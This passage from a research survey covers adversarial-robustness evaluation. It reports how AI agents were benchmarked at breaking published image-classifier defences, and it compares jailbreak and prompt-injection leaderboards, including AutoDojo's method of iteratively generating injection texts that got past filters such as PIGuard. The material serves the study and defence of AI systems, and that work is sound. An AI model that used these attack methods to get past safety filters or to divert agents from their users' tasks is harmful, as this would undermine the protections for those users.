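The team started from nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to arXiv in ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 on adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might propose a defence. The team then chose 211 by hand that had public code and differed in ways that matter to an attacker. They left out most variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the others. After a few hours' work on each paper, they could run the code of only 46. Outdated libraries and missing instructions caused most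 of the failures. Some papers propose several defences and some defences have several implementations, so the 46 papers yielded 51 programs to attack.

The other 24 defences come from a self-study course that Google published in 2020. They are also real defences from the literature, but rewritten to be as short and clear as possible.

The agent may receive the paper, its source code, a working function that runs the defended classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return an altered version of each image within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for handwritten digits. It can use any method, with no limit on time, money or failed attempts. A program can score the results without human judgement by checking the size of each change and counting the classifier's errors.

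Carlini and colleagues prefer to plot the robust accuracy of all the defences in sorted order. For a single number, they suggest either the average robust accuracy or the number of defences broken. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its accuracy without an attack. An attacker who returns the images unchanged leaves the average robust accuracy at 85.8%.

This second measure has a ceiling below 100%. The benchmark's TRADES model classifies 85.4% of images correctly without an attack, so an agent must reduce its accuracy to below 42.7%. The strongest known attack on RobustBench reduces it only to 53.08%. Unless somebody finds a much stronger attack, no agent can succeed on this entry, and the same is probably true of other adversarially trained models in the set.

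### What agents broke in 2025

None of the three language models first tested could write a working attack from the paper and the code alone, even in eight tries. When they could run their code and correct it up to 30 times, they broke three defences. Carlini and colleagues then split the work into four steps: run the classifier, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend that to PGD. The next table shows the share of defences that agents broke with this help. The last two rows come from the July 2025 conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025). The models are all from the AI company Anthropic, except in the last row, which pools several agents.

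| Agent | 51 real implementations | 24 teaching versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored nearly the same on the teaching versions, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than 3.5 Sonnet on real code but worse on the teaching versions. A benchmark made only of teaching versions would therefore have ranked the three models wrongly on attacking real defences, which is the work researchers need done.

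Much of the gap comes from the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, attacked 13 with FGSM and broke 11 with PGD, so it lost 20 before it could begin an attack. No agent in the March tests broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this old version lacks. Failures at later steps had more to do with understanding. One agent replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the pixel values, which is useless for finding errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never worked out how to get around gradient masking. Adding a published attack on the same defence to the agent's input barely helped, so knowledge of earlier attacks was not the bottleneck.

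The defences that experts had already re-tested show the same pattern. The table's last column gives low figures from the re-tests described earlier. The trained models are not always identical, so small differences in the figures mean little.

| Defence | No attack | Best agent, March 2025 | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0.16% |
| Purifier by Shi and colleagues | 86.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
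| TRADES | 85.4% | 57.2% | 53.08% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 11.3% |
| Purifier by Yoon and colleagues | 85.3% | no drop | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 91.1% | no working attack | 46.84% |

The agents came within a few points of the experts on the first three but achieved almost nothing on the last three. Breaking the last three had required correct gradients through a long or random computation and, in one case, an attack on a modified copy of the model.

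Carlini and colleagues paid between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence for the agents' attempts, depending on the model, so a leaderboard could afford to run an agent on every new entry. A failed attempt would be weak evidence that a defence is robust, though, since these agents also failed on defences that people had broken.

### Agents since then

Yao and colleagues' 2021 search tool already recombined known attacks automatically, but people had to prepare each defence for it. By mid-2025, agents could do that preparation for some defences, so the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks no longer holds in general.

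The 37% figure is an outdated measure of what agents can do. The latest model in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, a page with the agents' logs, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the conference version added Opus 4, from May 2025. Agents have improved greatly since, and many of the 2025 failures were ordinary programming failures. The share that agents could break in late 2026 is probably well above 37%, though these tests cannot show by how much.

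Studies of related tasks give similar evidence. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised algorithms for attacking language models that beat more than 30 earlier ones, and argues that such automated research should be the minimum test of any defence. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents a medical prediction model and a written specification for testing it, which included an FGSM attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 produced correct results in all 18 of their runs, while the older GPT-4o did so in 11 of 18. This was a small pilot by one author, and the specification told the agents exactly which attacks to carry out. The study shows that agents can run a standard test reliably, which is much easier than working out why a standard test fails.

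### Leaderboards for language models

Language models are also the systems under attack. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction planted in material that an agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Researchers usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that work. It is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

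*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) names HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, as the benchmarks for standardising tests of protection against jailbreaks. Each has a fixed list of harmful requests and a shared judge, usually another language model, that decides whether an answer is harmful, so different papers can at least attempt the same task and count successes in the same way. HarmBench mainly compares automated attacks and models' ability to refuse. JailbreakBench is closer to RobustBench and shares five of its authors, including Croce and Andriushchenko. The table compares the two, using the description of JailbreakBench in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

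| Feature | RobustBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | labelled pictures | requests that a model should refuse |
| Limit on the attacker | ε in a chosen norm | no comparable limit on the wording |
| Attack | AutoAttack on every entry, plus accepted adaptive results | several attacks, each with its own row |
| Failure | a wrong class | an answer that the judge calls harmful |
| Stored for reuse | trained models | attack texts and defences |
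| Check on usefulness | accuracy on unaltered pictures | harmless requests on the same topics |
| Systems tested | deterministic classifiers, mostly with public weights | open and closed language models |

HarmBench resembles JailbreakBench in the first four rows. It also doesn't require every entry to be tested against the same attack, so a low attack success rate may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. On JailbreakBench, for example, a white-box attack with 256,000 queries has a success rate of 1% against one defended model, while a black-box attack has a success rate of 0%.

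Storing the attack texts lets others check a result. But a designer who replays old texts against a new defence repeats DEEPSEC's mistake of testing a defended model with attacks made for a different model. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *AutoDojo* that most tests of defences against prompt injection use fixed, hand-written texts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 Nasr and colleagues got past twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks.

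### Why no AutoAttack has settled

AutoAttack relies on several properties of image classifiers that language models lack. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes these differences.

A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change to a pixel value. Text is discrete and has no equivalent of such small changes, so gradients are a much rougher guide to which change will help an attack. In early 2025, people still found inputs that caused worse failures than those found by automated methods. A fixed set of automated attacks would have missed many of the failures that a person could find.

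Jailbreaks also have no agreed ε. They have no original text to stay close to, and researchers nearly always allow any text. Under some threat models, the attacker can even retrain the language model. That would make the test pointless for an image classifier, because the attacker could train it to be wrong.

The judge can make mistakes. If it wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer gets an attack success rate of 3%. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, and that an attack can fool the judge as well as the model. A defence could also get a perfect score by using the benchmark's judge as a filter and blocking every answer it flags. Replacing the judge with people does not fully solve the problem, because a non-expert may not know whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

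Companies change their closed models without notice, so a 2024 score for a commercial chatbot may describe a system that no longer exists. The company may also have patched the model against the attack used in the test. RobustBench, by contrast, can run a new attack on a model from 2020 because it has the weights. With closed models, outsiders also often cannot tell whether the model itself or a separate filter stopped an attack.

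Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers are more optimistic, because preventing one kind of behaviour in every context may be simpler than classifying every picture correctly, and imperfect protection may be good enough in practice. They advise separating demonstrations that a deployed system can cause harm from work on narrow, formal problems like robustness within an ℓ∞ budget. They consider the demonstrations useful even if nobody can measure the harm precisely, but argue that scientific progress needs the formal problems.

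### Counting attempts

The number of attempts is the closest substitute for a perturbation budget, and it affects the results just as much. In a 2025 competition with 22 models, agents broke their rules in 20% to 60% of cases after one attempt and in nearly all cases after ten, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Companies have not settled on a number of attempts to report, so readers cannot use their reports to rank Claude Opus 4.5 against GPT-5. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic reported a 4.7% attack success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 after one attempt and 33.6% after ten in coding tasks, whereas OpenAI reported only single attempts for GPT-5.

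A test from July 2026 avoided this problem by giving every model the same number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) lists the success rates within 15 attempts as 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT 5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the rate after 15 would be

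$$
1-(1-0.031)^{15}\approx 38\%,
$$

almost twice the measured figure. Some test cases are evidently much easier to break than others, and repeated attempts on the hard ones add little. So nobody can convert a one-attempt score into a 15-attempt score by calculation, any more than a score at 4/255 gives the score at 8/255.

### Tests that generate their own attacks

AutoDojo uses a standard procedure to find attacks but lets the attack differ for each defence. It builds on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, simulated settings in which agents handle tasks such as banking and travel. These settings largely avoid the need for a judge, because the program can check whether the agent took the planted action, such as sending a payment.

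The tester gives AutoDojo a planted goal, some existing injections and a second language model. In each round, this model receives the earlier texts and their scores and writes a new text, and AutoDojo runs the defended agent on it. The score is the number of user requests during which the agent carries out the planted goal. After a small, fixed number of rounds, AutoDojo returns the highest-scoring text it has generated. Like Square Attack, it needs no gradients, but it gets only a count of successes instead of class scores.

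One text has to work across several user requests, whereas robust accuracy allows a different change for every picture. If *s*ᵣ(*x*) is 1 when text *x* succeeds on request *r* and 0 otherwise, then

$$
\max_x \sum_r s_r(x)\;\le\;\sum_r \max_x s_r(x).
$$

Suppose one attack text works on the first two of three requests and another works only on the third. AutoDojo's main measure gives two successes because it uses the same text for every request, while choosing the best text for each request would give three. Ma and colleagues chose a shared text because a real attacker usually does not know what the user will ask. This is a reasonable threat model, but its scores are not worst-case scores in the RobustBench sense.

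AutoDojo tested ten defences and five language models. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, blocked all the fixed attacks on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks on this agent near zero, but only Progent did the same against AutoDojo's attacks. Most of the ten defences either remained insecure or made the agent considerably less useful. Attacks succeeded much more often when users let the content the agent read determine its actions, so the mix of tasks in a benchmark affects a defence's score.

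AutoDojo is adaptive in a weaker sense than the 2019 guidelines require. Its attacker does not know which defence it faces and has to infer this from the results. Progent's low score is encouraging, but an attacker who had studied Progent might do better.

Other researchers have started to use AutoDojo. *CoDeL* (2026), which proposes a defence trained against evolving attacks, reports an AutoDojo success rate of 8.1% against its own method and 18.9% against the best competitor. It also reports that its rate is 80.7% lower than PIGuard's, which implies about 42% for PIGuard, compared with 28.0% in the GPT-4o-mini test. The two tests may have used different agents or tasks. AutoDojo scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same agent, tasks and language model to write the attacks. AutoAttack does not depend on a second model, which is one reason its scores from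 2020 and 2024 can be compared.

The rules also differ between tests. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* allows up to ten rounds against each defence and shows the attacker the defence's explanations or the agent's responses, which AutoDojo withholds. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, uses 21 scenarios in which an attacking model can respond to the defender over several rounds. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0% and 1%, so a single-turn test would have made almost every defender look secure.
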